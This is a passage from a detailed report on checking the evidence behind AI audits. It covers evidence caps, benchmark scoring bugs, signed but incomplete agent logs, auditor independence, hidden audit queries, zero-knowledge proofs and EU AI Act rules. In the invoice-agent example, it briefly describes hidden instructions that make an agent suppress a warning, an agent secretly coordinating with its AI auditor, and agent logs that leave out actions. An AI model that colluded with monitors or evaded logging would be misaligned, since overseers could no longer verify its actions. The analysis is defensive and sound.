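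A second test used 150 scenarios drawn from EU and Austrian law. Two people supplied the correct answers, agreeing on every case and allowing 80 of the actions. The software wrongly allowed none, but it unnecessarily sent 30 of those 80 to a person. Gemma 4 31B, a language model that simply read the facts, matched the two people on 146 of the 150 scenarios and also wrongly allowed none. In this test, strict evidence rules created extra work with no visible gain in safety. But the test included only 70 actions that should have been stopped, and zero errors in 70 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 4%.

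Someone still has to decide which type of evidence suits which requirement. Gomez and colleagues offer a table for AI developers that pairs each record with a test an auditor could run on it. These are some of the entries:

| Record | What the auditor does with it |
| --- | --- |
| Safety framework | Looks for occasions when it stopped or changed a decision |
| Board and risk committee minutes | Checks whether any release went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns |
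| Saved copies of the model | Confirms that the version tested is the version released |
| Bias test reports | Checks that developers dealt with flagged problems before release |
| Full reports of adversarial testing | Checks that fixes address the cause and not just the prompts that worked |

In every row, the auditor starts with the document and then checks what happened because of it. The first test is informative mainly when it finds something. A framework that delayed two releases clearly has some influence on release decisions, but an absence of delays might mean either that the framework has no influence or that the company had no close calls.

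The check's result should also be specific enough to act on. *AspisAI* (2026), a system for checking one set of evidence against several standards, gives an example with an access policy, a report on login settings and a sample of the access log. In this example, coverage was only 85% because one database was still waiting for an upgrade. The output lists the field, the value found and the threshold it missed, so an engineer knows what to fix.

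### Four claims and what the evidence supports

An invented audit of the retail chain can put these rules together. The chain gives itself a score from 0 to 5 on each of four controls. The auditor then limits each score according to the best evidence the chain has supplied:

| Best accepted evidence | Highest score it can support |
| --- | --- |
| A policy or other statement | 1 |
| Settings or code the auditor can inspect | 2 |
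| A test report on the version in use | 3 |
| An operational log or similar records for the whole audit period | 4 |
| The above, plus a repeat test by an outsider | 5 |

If the evidence is favourable, the credited score is whichever is lower, the claim or the cap:

credited score = min(claimed score, cap).

| Control | Claimed | Evidence supplied | Cap | Credited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
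| Recruiters read every application scoring below 40 | 5 | Signed policy | 1 | 1 |
| The tool treats men and women alike | 4 | Bias test of the current version | 3 | 3 |
| Applicants who complain get a reply | 5 | Written procedure | 1 | 1 |
| Only two managers can change the tool's settings | 4 | Test report and a year's log of changes | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **18** | | | **9** |

The chain claimed 18 of 20 and gets credit for 9. A report of a test in which the software blocked an attempt to reject an unopened application would raise the cap on the reading rule to 3, and a year's log of which applications recruiters opened would raise it to 4. For complaints, the chain could submit a trial complaint and record the reply, then add a log of every real complaint with its date and outcome. The bias control needs a year of interview records broken down by sex. The settings control already has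 the evidence for its claim of 4. To support the two claims of 5, the chain would also need an outsider to repeat the tests.

A cap sets only the highest possible score, and the new evidence might be unfavourable. If the year's log resembles last quarter's, which shows that recruiters opened few of the low-scoring applications, handing it over would raise the cap to 4 but lower the credited score to 0.

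The bias control shows a limit of this approach. The vendor got its good result by adding points to some women's scores, but the test report is genuine and covers the current version, so it still scores the full 3. Saparning writes that requiring evidence prevents both paper compliance and metric gaming. In this example, the requirement catches paper compliance at once, but catches metric gaming only if the next item on the list measures something closer to what happens to applicants, such as interviews.

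### A minimum for each control

Suppose the chain needs 10 of 20 points to pass, an average of 2.5 per control, and it has 9. The cheapest way to get another point is to pay an outsider to repeat the test of the settings control, raising that claim to 5. The credited scores become 1, 3, 1 and 5, and the chain passes, even though it still has only paper evidence for the reading rule and for complaints.

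If the rule instead requires at least 3 on every control, the extra point doesn't help, and the chain has to produce evidence for the two controls that fall short. An average encourages an auditee to spend money where points are cheapest instead of on its weakest control. It can also hide more weak controls as the total number of controls grows. On Bhaladhare's scale, an organisation could reach 60% with 12 of the 30 controls completely absent, if the other 18 scored 5. However, Bhaladhare's reports list every control that scores 2 or below, starting with the worst.

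By default, Saparning requires high-risk systems to meet a minimum on each of five dimensions. Where safety is at stake, the lower end of the score's confidence interval also has to exceed the threshold. If the threshold is 80, a score of 84 with an interval from 79 to 89 would fail. The applicant could narrow the interval by testing more, so it has less reason to run one small test and stop.

A minimum is also less forgiving of auditors' mistakes. Suppose an organisation meets all 30 requirements, but the auditor has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the evidence for each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one goes wrong is

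1 − 0.95^30 = 0.79.

So about four in five fully compliant organisations would fail at the first attempt. A strict minimum therefore works best when it covers a short list of important controls and organisations can supply better evidence before the decision is final. Saparning allows a weighted average for low-risk administrative systems, where a wrongful refusal may do more harm than a weak control.

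The auditee must also not be able to redefine the controls. If the chain could merge complaints and settings into one control called "governance", it might submit the settings log as evidence for both. Similarly, the on-device rubric lets an assessor rate one component by itself, but narrowing the boundary this way doesn't improve the rating of the whole feature.

### "Not shown" is different from "failed"

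After the check, the chain has shown 9 points and claimed another 9 without showing them. Reporting this as 45% compliance would be wrong, because recruiters might be reading every application and the log might be on a server nobody thought to search. Marking the unshown points "failed" would be a claim about what recruiters did, and the auditor has no evidence for it.

The two results also need different remedies. If a control is not shown, the chain should look for the records or start keeping them, whereas a failed control means the chain has to change how its recruiters work. An auditor who writes "failed" for both might lead managers to redesign a control that was working.

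*Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* handles this by labelling an unresolved control "undetermined". If one important part of a feature is undetermined, the whole rating is too, so an assessor can't average the gap away. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues similarly distinguish missing evidence, which sends a case to a person for review, from a known violation, which leads to a refusal.

Separate labels encourage organisations to withhold damaging evidence if "not shown" has milder consequences than "failed". The chain's reading rule currently earns 1 point for its policy. If the chain hands over the damaging log, it loses that point and gets a "failed" on its record. A scheme can remove this incentive by giving both labels the same effect on the decision. Under a minimum of 3, the chain doesn't pass in either case. The scheme can also set a deadline, after which it treats missing evidence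 as a refusal to provide it.

Etoua's proposal to report separate compliance and assurance scores fits this approach. The compliance score measures whether the organisation meets the requirements, and the assurance score measures how reliable that finding is. A company with little evidence could score high on compliance but low on assurance.

### When the evidence conflicts

If the chain did hand over its log, the auditor would have a policy requiring recruiters to read every application and a log showing that they read few. Under Etoua's rule, the highest level of evidence decides the verdict, not an average, so the log outweighs the policy and the control fails.

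Suppose instead that the log shows recruiters opening every application, but the software's code has no function that records this. The log is still the higher-level evidence, so the verdict would favour the chain, even though something is clearly wrong with the log. Etoua's system alerts the auditor when stronger evidence appears to pass while weaker evidence fails. The auditor then has to find out where the log came from.

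Automatic checks for contradictions had only a small effect in Mohsenzadegan and colleagues' artificial cases. When the researchers turned them off, accuracy fell from 98.88% to 98.80%, and fewer than 1% of simulated attacks succeeded. Contradictions may have been rare in those cases, or other checks may have caught most of them.

An auditee can also avoid a contradiction by leaving out inconvenient evidence. The on-device rubric partly addresses this by requiring assessors to decide which questions matter before they see the results, so nobody can dismiss an awkward question as irrelevant afterwards. The list of required evidence also helps if it names the types most likely to contain bad news, such as complaints and incident records.

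### Evidence about an old version

The bias test in the worked example covers the current version of the tool. The vendor's original report was accurate, but it covered a retired version. If that report were the evidence, the cap on the bias control would be 1 instead of 3, and the chain's total would drop from 9 to 7.

Most evidence about AI goes out of date quickly. Proof is typically six months old by the time an auditor asks for it, according to *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026). Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major frontier models come out roughly every 110 days, so six-month-old evidence could easily describe a model that has since been replaced.

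Audit evidence goes out of date at different speeds. Gomez and colleagues expect tests of a model's behaviour to lose their value fastest, because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards. Reviews of who can approve a release stay valid longest, since companies seldom change those arrangements. A single expiry date for a whole audit would therefore be too late for some findings and too early for others.

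Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with a list of the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. For the bias test, the assumptions might be the version number, the cut-off score and the kinds of jobs the chain is filling. The result would still hold if the vendor changed only the colour of a button, but it would lapse the day the vendor retrained the model, even if the certificate had ten months left.

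The on-device rubric also requires assessors to repeat the same test cases after a relevant change. The paper's example is Recall, a Windows feature that saves images of the user's screen. In 2024 Microsoft redesigned how users opt in and who can reach the stored images, so any earlier rating would have been out of date.

Software can keep some of this evidence current. The system in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* generates compliance records during model training, and its developers tested it on a credit-scoring model and a medical imaging system. But training records provide little evidence about later use. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), a specification from a European standards body, is meant for systems that keep changing. It describes how to turn broad legal requirements into criteria an organisation can monitor,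 which ETSI says allows continuous evidence collection and automated reporting.

### How far the auditor could look

A credited score depends on what the auditee supplied, and its reliability also depends on how much the auditor could check independently. Brundage and colleagues capture this in four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier AI companies. A high level means that the auditor can be confident in the findings, which could include that the company's safeguards are terrible.

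| Level | Typical length | Can detect | Cannot detect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Sloppy safety work; selective reporting of test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden systems; sophisticated fraud |
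| AAL-3, high | Several years | Most concealment; major training runs the company did not disclose | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, even by a well-funded company | Few likely sources of error remain |

At AAL-1, the auditor queries several versions of one system from outside and can switch off some of its safety filters to see what they were blocking. The auditor reads documents and interviews key staff, but mostly takes the company's word for the rest. The conclusion resembles an accountant's limited assurance. An auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

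Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI generally. They say this level can't detect a gap between documentation and practice. A company could therefore pass with paper compliance in everything except the tested abilities of its model. They defend AAL-1 as the best that auditors had done by January 2026, and say it still provides meaningful evidence beyond a company's self-assessment.

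AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an auditor can test for most of the problems in the earlier cases and experiments. The auditor gets partial access to the model's internals, samples of training and testing logs, information on past incidents, and interviews across several departments. The auditor repeats some of the company's tests, which can expose a company that reported only its best results. Statistical comparisons show whether the model under audit is the one customers use. The auditor also looks for sandbagging and other behaviour that could distort the results. The auditor can now reach a positive conclusion, for instance that it reproduced the company's results and confirmed that the company followed its own rules before a release.

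An AAL-2 auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively lying. AAL-3 removes most of the need for that trust. The auditor has full access to every model, can examine any decision, and tracks the company's use of computing power closely enough to notice a large undisclosed training run. Someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit, as in the Gujarat reform. Even so, Brundage and colleagues think a very sceptical outsider would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

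For AAL-4, the researchers borrow from the verification of arms control treaties. Several independently selected teams make unannounced inspections, test samples of the hardware for tampering, and offer rewards to staff who report hidden computing power. Other specialists try to defeat these checks. Such an audit would be extremely intrusive and is intended for uses such as verifying an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

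In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected auditors to be ready for AAL-2 by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

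## How evidence checks can fail and be strengthened

An auditee can supply every item an evidence-sufficiency check requires and still receive a score it doesn't deserve. Even if no one intends to deceive the auditor, a bug may have produced the result in the test report, or the log may lack the one event that matters.

### Test results that come from bugs

Researchers sometimes check a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, by editing the questions. If they change only the wording, a model's score should stay about the same. If they change the meaning, the score should usually move. They can compare the two effects with a ratio:

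change in score from editing the meaning / change in score from editing the wording.

In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) calculated this ratio for five safety benchmarks and two small open models, and recorded the errors in their own software. They sorted these errors into five kinds, each of which can produce a believable number.

An edit to a test question may never reach the model. The researchers' software relabelled the answer choices in one file, but the scoring program built its questions in another file that nobody had updated. On two benchmarks, none of these edits changed the question. The model's answers would then stay the same, which would look like evidence that labels don't affect it.

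The software may also misread the answers. One program found a recognisable answer in only 44% of the model's replies and marked the other 56% wrong. An edit that changed only how the model phrased its answers could therefore change its score.

The scoring may not match the benchmark's rules. CrowS-Pairs consists of pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. The software counted the stereotyped sentence as correct, so a score of 0.99, which looked like excellent fairness, meant the model nearly always preferred the stereotype. On another benchmark, ToxiGen, the program looked for two particular words among the model's 50 likeliest next words, usually found neither, and chose the more common answer by default. As a result, edits to the wording did not change the score, and edits to the meaning changed it by 0.2 only because the correct answers had changed. The ratio of the meaning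 change to the wording change has a minimum denominator of 0.01, so it would be 0.2/0.01 = 20, which looks impressive even though the score did not reflect the model's answers.

The margin of error may be wrong because the software treats the original and edited questions as unrelated. Suppose a model gets 100 of 200 questions right, and editing the questions makes it fail ten of those, so its score falls by 5 points. A calculation that pairs each question with its edited version gives a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the fall is probably real. If the software ignores the pairing, the standard error is about 5 points and the same fall looks like chance.

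A correct number can still be ambiguous. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions that differ only in which group a person belongs to, and a fair model should not change its answer. One model's score didn't change at all, which could mean that the model was fair or that the test had failed to measure anything.

Li and colleagues propose six checks before anyone relies on such a result:

| Check | In place in their study? |
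| --- | --- |
| Fewer than 20% of edits leave the question unchanged, and the software can read at least 95% of answers | Partly |
| The score on unedited questions beats guessing by at least two standard errors | Yes |
| Edits to the wording change the score by at least 0.02, so the ratio doesn't divide by almost nothing | Yes |
| The margin of error pairs each question with its edited version | Yes |
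| The report states whether a good model should change its answers | Proposed |
| Each repair comes with an inspection of the new outputs and a test that fails on the old bug | Proposed |

The researchers call a result "confirmatory" only if it passes all six checks. Because two of the checks were still proposals, none of their ten results could qualify, however good the data. The absence of confirmatory results is therefore no evidence against the benchmarks. A more informative finding is that eight of the ten would have fallen short even if both proposed checks had been in place. Three were ineligible because the edits missed what the program scored or because the ratio didn't suit the benchmark. Three depended on scoring programs that the researchers had not validated, and two failed a numerical check. The two results for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods,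 had none of these problems.

The ToxiGen bug appeared while the researchers were repairing another one. They therefore want auditors to publish a history of every error, including the wrong number a reader would have seen and how much the correction changed it. This would help, but auditors would still be reporting on themselves. A team may also search harder for bugs when a result is disappointing, so that even correct repairs push its results in one direction. An auditor should ask whether the team inspected its good results as closely as its bad ones. The study covers one team's software and 200 questions per benchmark, so it shows that these faults occur but not how often.

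### Signed logs with missing entries

A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries, and it is complete if it contains every event it should. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates the difference with a hypothetical firm whose AI agent emails documents to outsiders. The firm claims that a person approves every external email. To make the claim checkable, the auditor narrows it to emails with attachments in March and requires each one to have an approval that names the recipient and the file.

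The agent's log is signed, and each entry includes a hash of the previous one, forming a hash chain meant to expose later changes. The signatures and hashes are all valid, and the log lists three emails. But the firm's mail gateway, the server that every outgoing email passes through, recorded four from the agent's account.

The chain couldn't reveal the missing email because it links only the entries that exist. If the software never wrote an entry for the fourth email, the second and third entries each still contain the correct hash of the entry before. Zhao turns this into a proof. Suppose two versions of March have identical logs, but in one the agent sent only three approved emails, and in the other it also sent an unapproved email that it left out of the log. An auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict on both, so they can't soundly confirm the claim in either.

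The gateway's record alone doesn't show who sent the fourth email, since a person might have used the same account. Zhao classes that email as undecidable until another record shows who sent it. The firm's claim is easier to refute than to confirm, because confirming it would require evidence about every email. One other email was enough to disprove it, since the agent's log contained only a click in the agent's own chat window, and the complete log of the separate server that issues approvals contained no approval for that email.

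*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on coding agents. A program called a harness runs such an agent, passes its commands to other software and writes the log. The researchers made one harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. All 28 logs still passed the hash-chain check. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, another widely used harness, SWE-agent, left commands the model had issued out of its log without any interference. Across five harnesses, only 33 of 365 unaltered logs would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

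Reading logs carefully isn't enough to catch tampering. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs and asked AI models and people whether anyone had tampered with them. They then tried comparing logs with a second record, kept outside the harness, of what passed between the harness and the model.

| Method | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 reads the log | 49% | 5% |
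| DeepSeek V4 Pro reads the log | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro reads the log | 85% | 42% |
| Three people read the log and vote | 37% | 10% |
| Software compares it with the outside record | 97% (64 of 66) | 0% (0 of 84) |

The last row comes from a different set of runs, but the gap is too wide for that to explain much of it. Omissions are items that appear only in the outside record, and inventions are items that appear only in the log.

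An ordinary business may already have a second record to check the first against. If the retail chain's email system sent 12,000 rejection letters last quarter and its hiring log contains 11,200 rejections, 800 rejections are missing from the log.

A second record is complete only for the channels it covers. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes a design for recording what AI agents do, in which independent software numbers every entry on each channel it watches. A gap in the numbering reveals a missing entry. The numbering can't reveal actions on channels the software doesn't watch. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

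### Whose records the auditor uses

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that independence depends on more than who employs the auditor. They give an audit three grades from 0 to 3, based on who controls the auditor, whether the auditor's AI tools share components with the system under audit, and who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three.

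They illustrate this with an AI agent that checks invoices and four things that could go wrong. A supplier's note might contain hidden instructions that make the agent suppress a warning. The agent might miss a duplicate invoice with altered payment details. An operator might edit the log afterwards. Or the agent might secretly coordinate with the AI system auditing it. The model gives the probability that an audit finds and reports each problem after the agent has missed it:

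| Auditor | Records | Hidden instructions | Duplicate invoice | Edited log | Secret coordination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal team, same model family as the agent | Provider's logs | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal team, different models | Attested | 51.6% | 60% | 60% | 51.6% |
| Regulator's appointee, different models | Provider's logs | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Regulator's appointee, different models | Attested | 85.9% | 100% | 100% | 85.9% |

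"Attested" records come from protected hardware that can prove which software produced them. The worst case is the lowest figure in each row, because an adversary would choose the problem the auditor is least likely to find. The worst case is zero for anyone who relies on the provider's logs.

The zeros arise because the model multiplies the chance that the auditor catches a problem by the chance that the auditor reports it, then by 1 if the records could reveal the problem or 0 if they couldn't. The researchers assume that only tamper-evident records can reveal an edited log or secret coordination. A provider can rewrite its own logs, so if the auditor has only those logs, the result for both problems is 0, however skilled or independent the auditor is.

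These percentages come from assumptions, not measurements. The 5.9%, for example, assumes that 90% of the agent's misses have causes it shares with an auditor from the same model family, and that an internal team reports 60% of what it catches. Other reasonable assumptions gave results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The zeros don't depend on those assumptions, but they are too pessimistic for an auditor who has another source, such as bank statements that contradict the edited log. Still, the model shows why changing who appoints the auditor may not be enough if the auditor sees only the provider's logs.

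An attested record can still give a false impression of what it covers. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a monitoring service that collected thousands of web pages. For 74 addresses, its software returned exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most it could read, so it had probably cut those pages off. A hash of each result would still be valid, but only for the part the software had read. Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to show whether the observation finished, what it was meant to cover and what it left out.

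### Hiding the audit queries

An auditee that knows the queries can falsify just enough answers to pass. Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the queries among many others. The auditor and the auditee agree on a large set of candidate queries. The auditee answers all of them and sends a fingerprint of the full table of answers, which stops it from changing an answer later. The auditor then picks a random sample and looks up only those answers, using private information retrieval.

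In simplified form, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a 1 in the position of the answer it wants and a 0 everywhere else. The auditee combines this list with its table of answers without decrypting it and returns a result that only the auditor can read. The auditor learns only the answer it selected, and the auditee never learns which one that was.

The lookups take little time and data. With a 128-kibibyte table, which could in principle hold about a million yes-or-no answers, each lookup took about a millisecond and used 8 kibibytes of traffic. With an 8-gibibyte table, each took 3.6 seconds and used 2.4 mebibytes. These figures exclude the initial set-up, and the auditee also has to answer every candidate case.

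The researchers then calculated how likely an auditor with 50 check queries would be to catch an auditee hiding half of its fairness gap:

| Dataset and groups compared | False answers, queries known | False answers, queries hidden | Detection, queries known | Detection, queries hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffending, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Reoffending, by sex | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
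| Credit, by sex | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Hiding the queries roughly quadruples the number of false answers, but their share only doubles because the candidate set is twice the size of the audit sample.

The table probably overstates the gain. The figure of 156 false answers assumes that the auditee removes its whole gap across the candidate set to be safe. The researchers meant to model an auditee that wants an 80% chance of passing, and a standard sampling calculation suggests it would need only about 95. An auditor with 50 check queries would then catch it about 75% of the time, not much better than the 68% for known queries. The gain is larger when the auditor's sample is small or the auditee wants to be nearly certain of passing.

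Meta's approach in Japan would have been harder if regulators had hidden their searches in a list of thousands, because Meta would have had to clean up the results for the whole list. Meta could still have ignored any scam that none of the listed searches returned, so the list has to represent real use.

### Comparing the audit with real use

An auditee can defeat hidden queries by answering the entire candidate set with a fairer model than the one its customers use. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose catching this by comparing the answers the auditor receives with answers collected from the public interface.

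In one simulation, a company's model predicted high incomes for women at only 0.24 times the rate for men. To reach a ratio of 0.80 in the audit, the company had to change about a third of the women's negative answers to positive. The auditor compared 127 answers with data from the public interface and detected the manipulation 70% of the time. The auditor had a total of 750 queries, so each one used for this comparison left one fewer for measuring fairness.

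The check allows for some mismatches between the two sources. The audit interface recorded each person's sex, but the public one contained only first names, so the auditor guessed sex from the last letter of the name. The guess was correct for 94.2% of the names. An honest company would therefore produce about seven mismatches in 127, and the auditor flags a company only when there are clearly more.

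The auditor has to establish how often the guesses are wrong without the company's help. If the company convinced the auditor that the guesses were right only 70% of the time, the auditor would expect 38 mismatches and could dismiss real manipulation as noise.

Outside simulations, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues point to differences between TikTok's official data interface and its public one around the 2024 European elections, though such differences may come from technical faults rather than deception. Comparing the interfaces also fails if the company recognises the auditor in the public one. Auditors can disguise themselves by changing internet addresses and imitating ordinary users, but this is harder in hiring, where invented applications may also waste recruiters' time.

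### Proofs about a secret model

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about its model, such as its accuracy on a dataset, without revealing the model. The company first publishes a commitment, which keeps the model hidden but stops the company from swapping it for another. Customers can later demand a proof that their answers came from the committed model, so the company can't switch models after the audit.

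Even a valid proof may give the auditor little information about future behaviour. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, simulated a company that saw the audit data before committing to a model. The company designed its training data so that a model honestly trained on it would do well on the audit cases. It could then prove accuracy above 99%, but the model scored below 30% on new cases from the same source. Six of the nine published schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable to this kind of attack.

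The remedy is for the company to commit to its model before the auditor draws new test cases. The auditor shouldn't reuse those cases once the company has seen them. Timing also matters in spot checks. *NanoZK* (2026) splits a language model's proof by layer so that an auditor can check only some of the layers. This is safe only if the company commits to the proofs for every layer before it learns which ones the auditor will check.

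How long a cryptographic proof takes depends on the model. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), proving one answer from a model that works on tables of data took less than a second, and checking the proof took 135 to 327 milliseconds. Larger models can be run on protected hardware instead, but the auditor has to trust that hardware. In earlier studies the paper cites, image-recognition models took 1.05 to 2.13 times as long to run this way. Ghanem and Al-Bander judge that cryptographic proofs are not yet ready for everyday use with the largest models. A proof about the retail chain's tool would also not show how the chain's recruiters use the scores.

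### Reconstructing one recent case

The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* proposes proof drills, which need no cryptography. In a drill, an auditor or regulator picks one recent decision that an AI system influenced, and the organisation has to reconstruct it from its records within a set time. The article suggests starting from 72 hours and adjusting for risk.

In the hiring example, the auditor might choose an applicant the chain rejected last month. The chain would have to produce:

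- the application, the score and what the recruiter did, with times
- the version and settings of the tool on that day, and who had approved them
- the information that most affected the score, and where it came from
- the person responsible, the checks that took place and any later changes.

A chain with only a fairness policy would fail immediately. According to The Regulatory Review, a failure reveals a weakness that the organisation should fix before a second drill, but it isn't proof of wrongdoing.

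One drill says little about cases in general. If the chain can't reconstruct 10% of its decisions, a single random drill has a 10% chance of finding one of them. Twelve monthly drills would find at least one with probability

1 − 0.9^12 = 0.72.

The auditor has to choose the case, or the chain could prepare a perfect file in advance. The chain could also write missing records within the three days. The auditor can guard against this by comparing the file with something the chain couldn't easily rewrite, such as the email the applicant received or hashes registered before the drill began.

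Even an honest organisation will have some missing records. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) therefore proposes records that can still narrow down what an agent could have done when some evidence is missing. Tests of the core software supported the design, but Tallam has not yet tried the full system on a live agent.

A drill mainly tests record-keeping. The chain could reconstruct every decision perfectly and still discriminate, which only a comparison across many applicants would reveal.

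### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Evidence checks are hardest on small firms, because much of the work of keeping logs and answering an auditor is the same for ten employees as for ten thousand. But some of the strongest checks take little work. A drill covers only one case, and a firm may already keep a second record, such as mail gateway logs, for other reasons. A small firm can also use the vendor's test report for the tool's general behaviour and supply only the records of its own use. It shouldn't rely on the vendor for everything, since New York's pooled audits could hide how the tool worked for a particular employer.

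If a small firm can't afford real evidence, a cheaper check may only produce worthless reports, as underpriced audits did in Gujarat. Sharing the cost through a central fund or requiring evidence for fewer controls would be better.

Logs can contain a lot of private information. Deleting them quickly would protect people but leave auditors with no logs to check. The EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, according to *ComplianceAtlas* (2026). *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends recording events selectively and restricting who can read them. It also warns that most agents keep a simple log file that malicious add-ons can overwrite, so tighter access would help protect both people's privacy and the logs' integrity.

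The auditor often doesn't need the sensitive part of a record. Zhao proposes that the second record contain only the fields needed to decide the claim. For the chain's reading rule, these are an application number, the recruiter's name and the times, but not the application itself. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of every entry and lets the owner reveal entries one at a time. The auditor should choose which entries to open, because the owner could keep damaging ones encrypted.

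Bias tests are harder to reconcile with privacy, because the auditor has to measure the sensitive information itself. An auditor can't compare outcomes for men and women if the chain has deleted every applicant's sex. The chain could store that information separately and release only totals, but the auditor would then need a way to check them.

Companies also object that auditors might expose trade secrets. This is a weak objection to hidden queries, since the auditor learns no more answers than in an ordinary black-box audit of the same size, and zero-knowledge proofs reveal even less. The objection is stronger when an auditor needs to know why a system behaves as it does, which may require access to code or training data. The Regulatory Review suggests controlled access, redaction or structured summaries, provided that a reviewer can still verify the evidence. A summary therefore has to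 be traceable to the original, because otherwise the reviewer has only the company's word for what the original contains.

### Evidence made for the auditor

The hardest objection to answer comes from Power's account of auditing as a ritual. Once a check requires a certain record, organisations will produce it, whether or not the activity behind it has any value. If a log has to show that a person approved every action, someone may just click "approve" all day. Zhao warns that approving actions one at a time may encourage this, and prefers that people approve a defined batch through a separate server. Even then, the record can't show whether the person understood what they were approving.

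Auditors can reduce the problem by using records that are kept for a purpose other than the audit. A firm that falsifies its payroll will pay someone the wrong amount, and that person is likely to complain, whereas nobody outside the firm would notice a false entry in a log that exists only for the auditor. Unpredictable requests also help, because preparing one good file for a known inspection is much easier than preparing thousands in case an auditor picks one.

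The Regulatory Review would also limit drills to cases where the AI system changed a consequential step, so that organisations don't document every use of the software. But this may give the auditee an incentive to describe its system as unimportant, as employers can under New York's law, so the auditor also has to check that description against the records.

People will still produce some evidence just for show. If the chain logs how long each application is open, for example, recruiters can leave the window open while they do something else. The auditor could instead give experienced recruiters a random sample of the rejected applications, without the scores, and ask whom they would have interviewed. If they often pick applicants from this sample, the chain's recruiters are probably not giving low-scoring applications a fair reading, whatever the log contains.

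## What current laws require auditors to see

An auditor needs the rejected applications before asking recruiters to re-read them, and usually has only the access that a contract or a law provides. New York City's hiring law requires little beyond impact ratios. The European Union and the states of California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require other kinds of evidence, but as of December 2026 several of the most demanding duties did not yet apply.

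### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its most detailed evidence rules for "high-risk" systems. Some of these are parts of products such as medical devices. Others are standalone systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as policing, credit and recruitment. The retail chain's scoring tool would fall under Annex III.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which appeared on 24 July 2026, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to National Law Review, and on 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to Leaseurope, a leasing-industry association. The law firm Cobalt explains that the technical standards, assessment arrangements and official guidelines were still unfinished.

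Once the duties apply, the provider (the company that develops the system) will need a file of technical documentation. Annex IV of the 2024 text lists its contents: the system's purpose and version, how developers built it, its data, and the arrangements for human oversight and risk management. The file must also describe the tests and metrics, including any for discriminatory effects, and contain test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, so a policy alone won't be enough. But the provider chooses the metrics, so a gamed result could still come with a properly signed report. The July amendment also simplifies the documentation duties of smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

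Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use, but the article lists specific entries only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A vendor of hiring software therefore has to decide which other events matter, and it might log every score but not whether a recruiter opened the application.

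Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale, for as long as it is in use. This duty is the most likely to expose a gamed metric, but only if the monitoring plan, which the provider writes, covers outcomes such as interviews. The European Commission, the EU's executive, was supposed to adopt a binding template for these plans. Under the amendment, it will instead issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, according to the law firm Steptoe.

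### Self-assessment and outside assessment

For most stand-alone systems, nobody outside the company has to look at this evidence before the system goes on sale. The provider follows Annex VI, which DATUREX's *Annex VI* reprints in full. Without having to run any new tests, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act, examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system complies, and checks that its development process and monitoring match the documentation.

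Biometric systems are the main exception. As activeMind.legal's *Article 43* shows, a provider that has applied the official harmonised standards can either assess itself or bring in a notified body, the kind of certifier PIP hired for its breast implants. A provider that hasn't applied them must use a notified body.

Like PIP's certifier, this notified body starts with the quality system and the technical documentation, but Annex VII also lets it see the training and test data and require more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it has to carry out adequate tests itself. It can refuse a certificate if the evidence is insufficient, which makes this procedure the closest thing in the Act to an evidence-sufficiency check.

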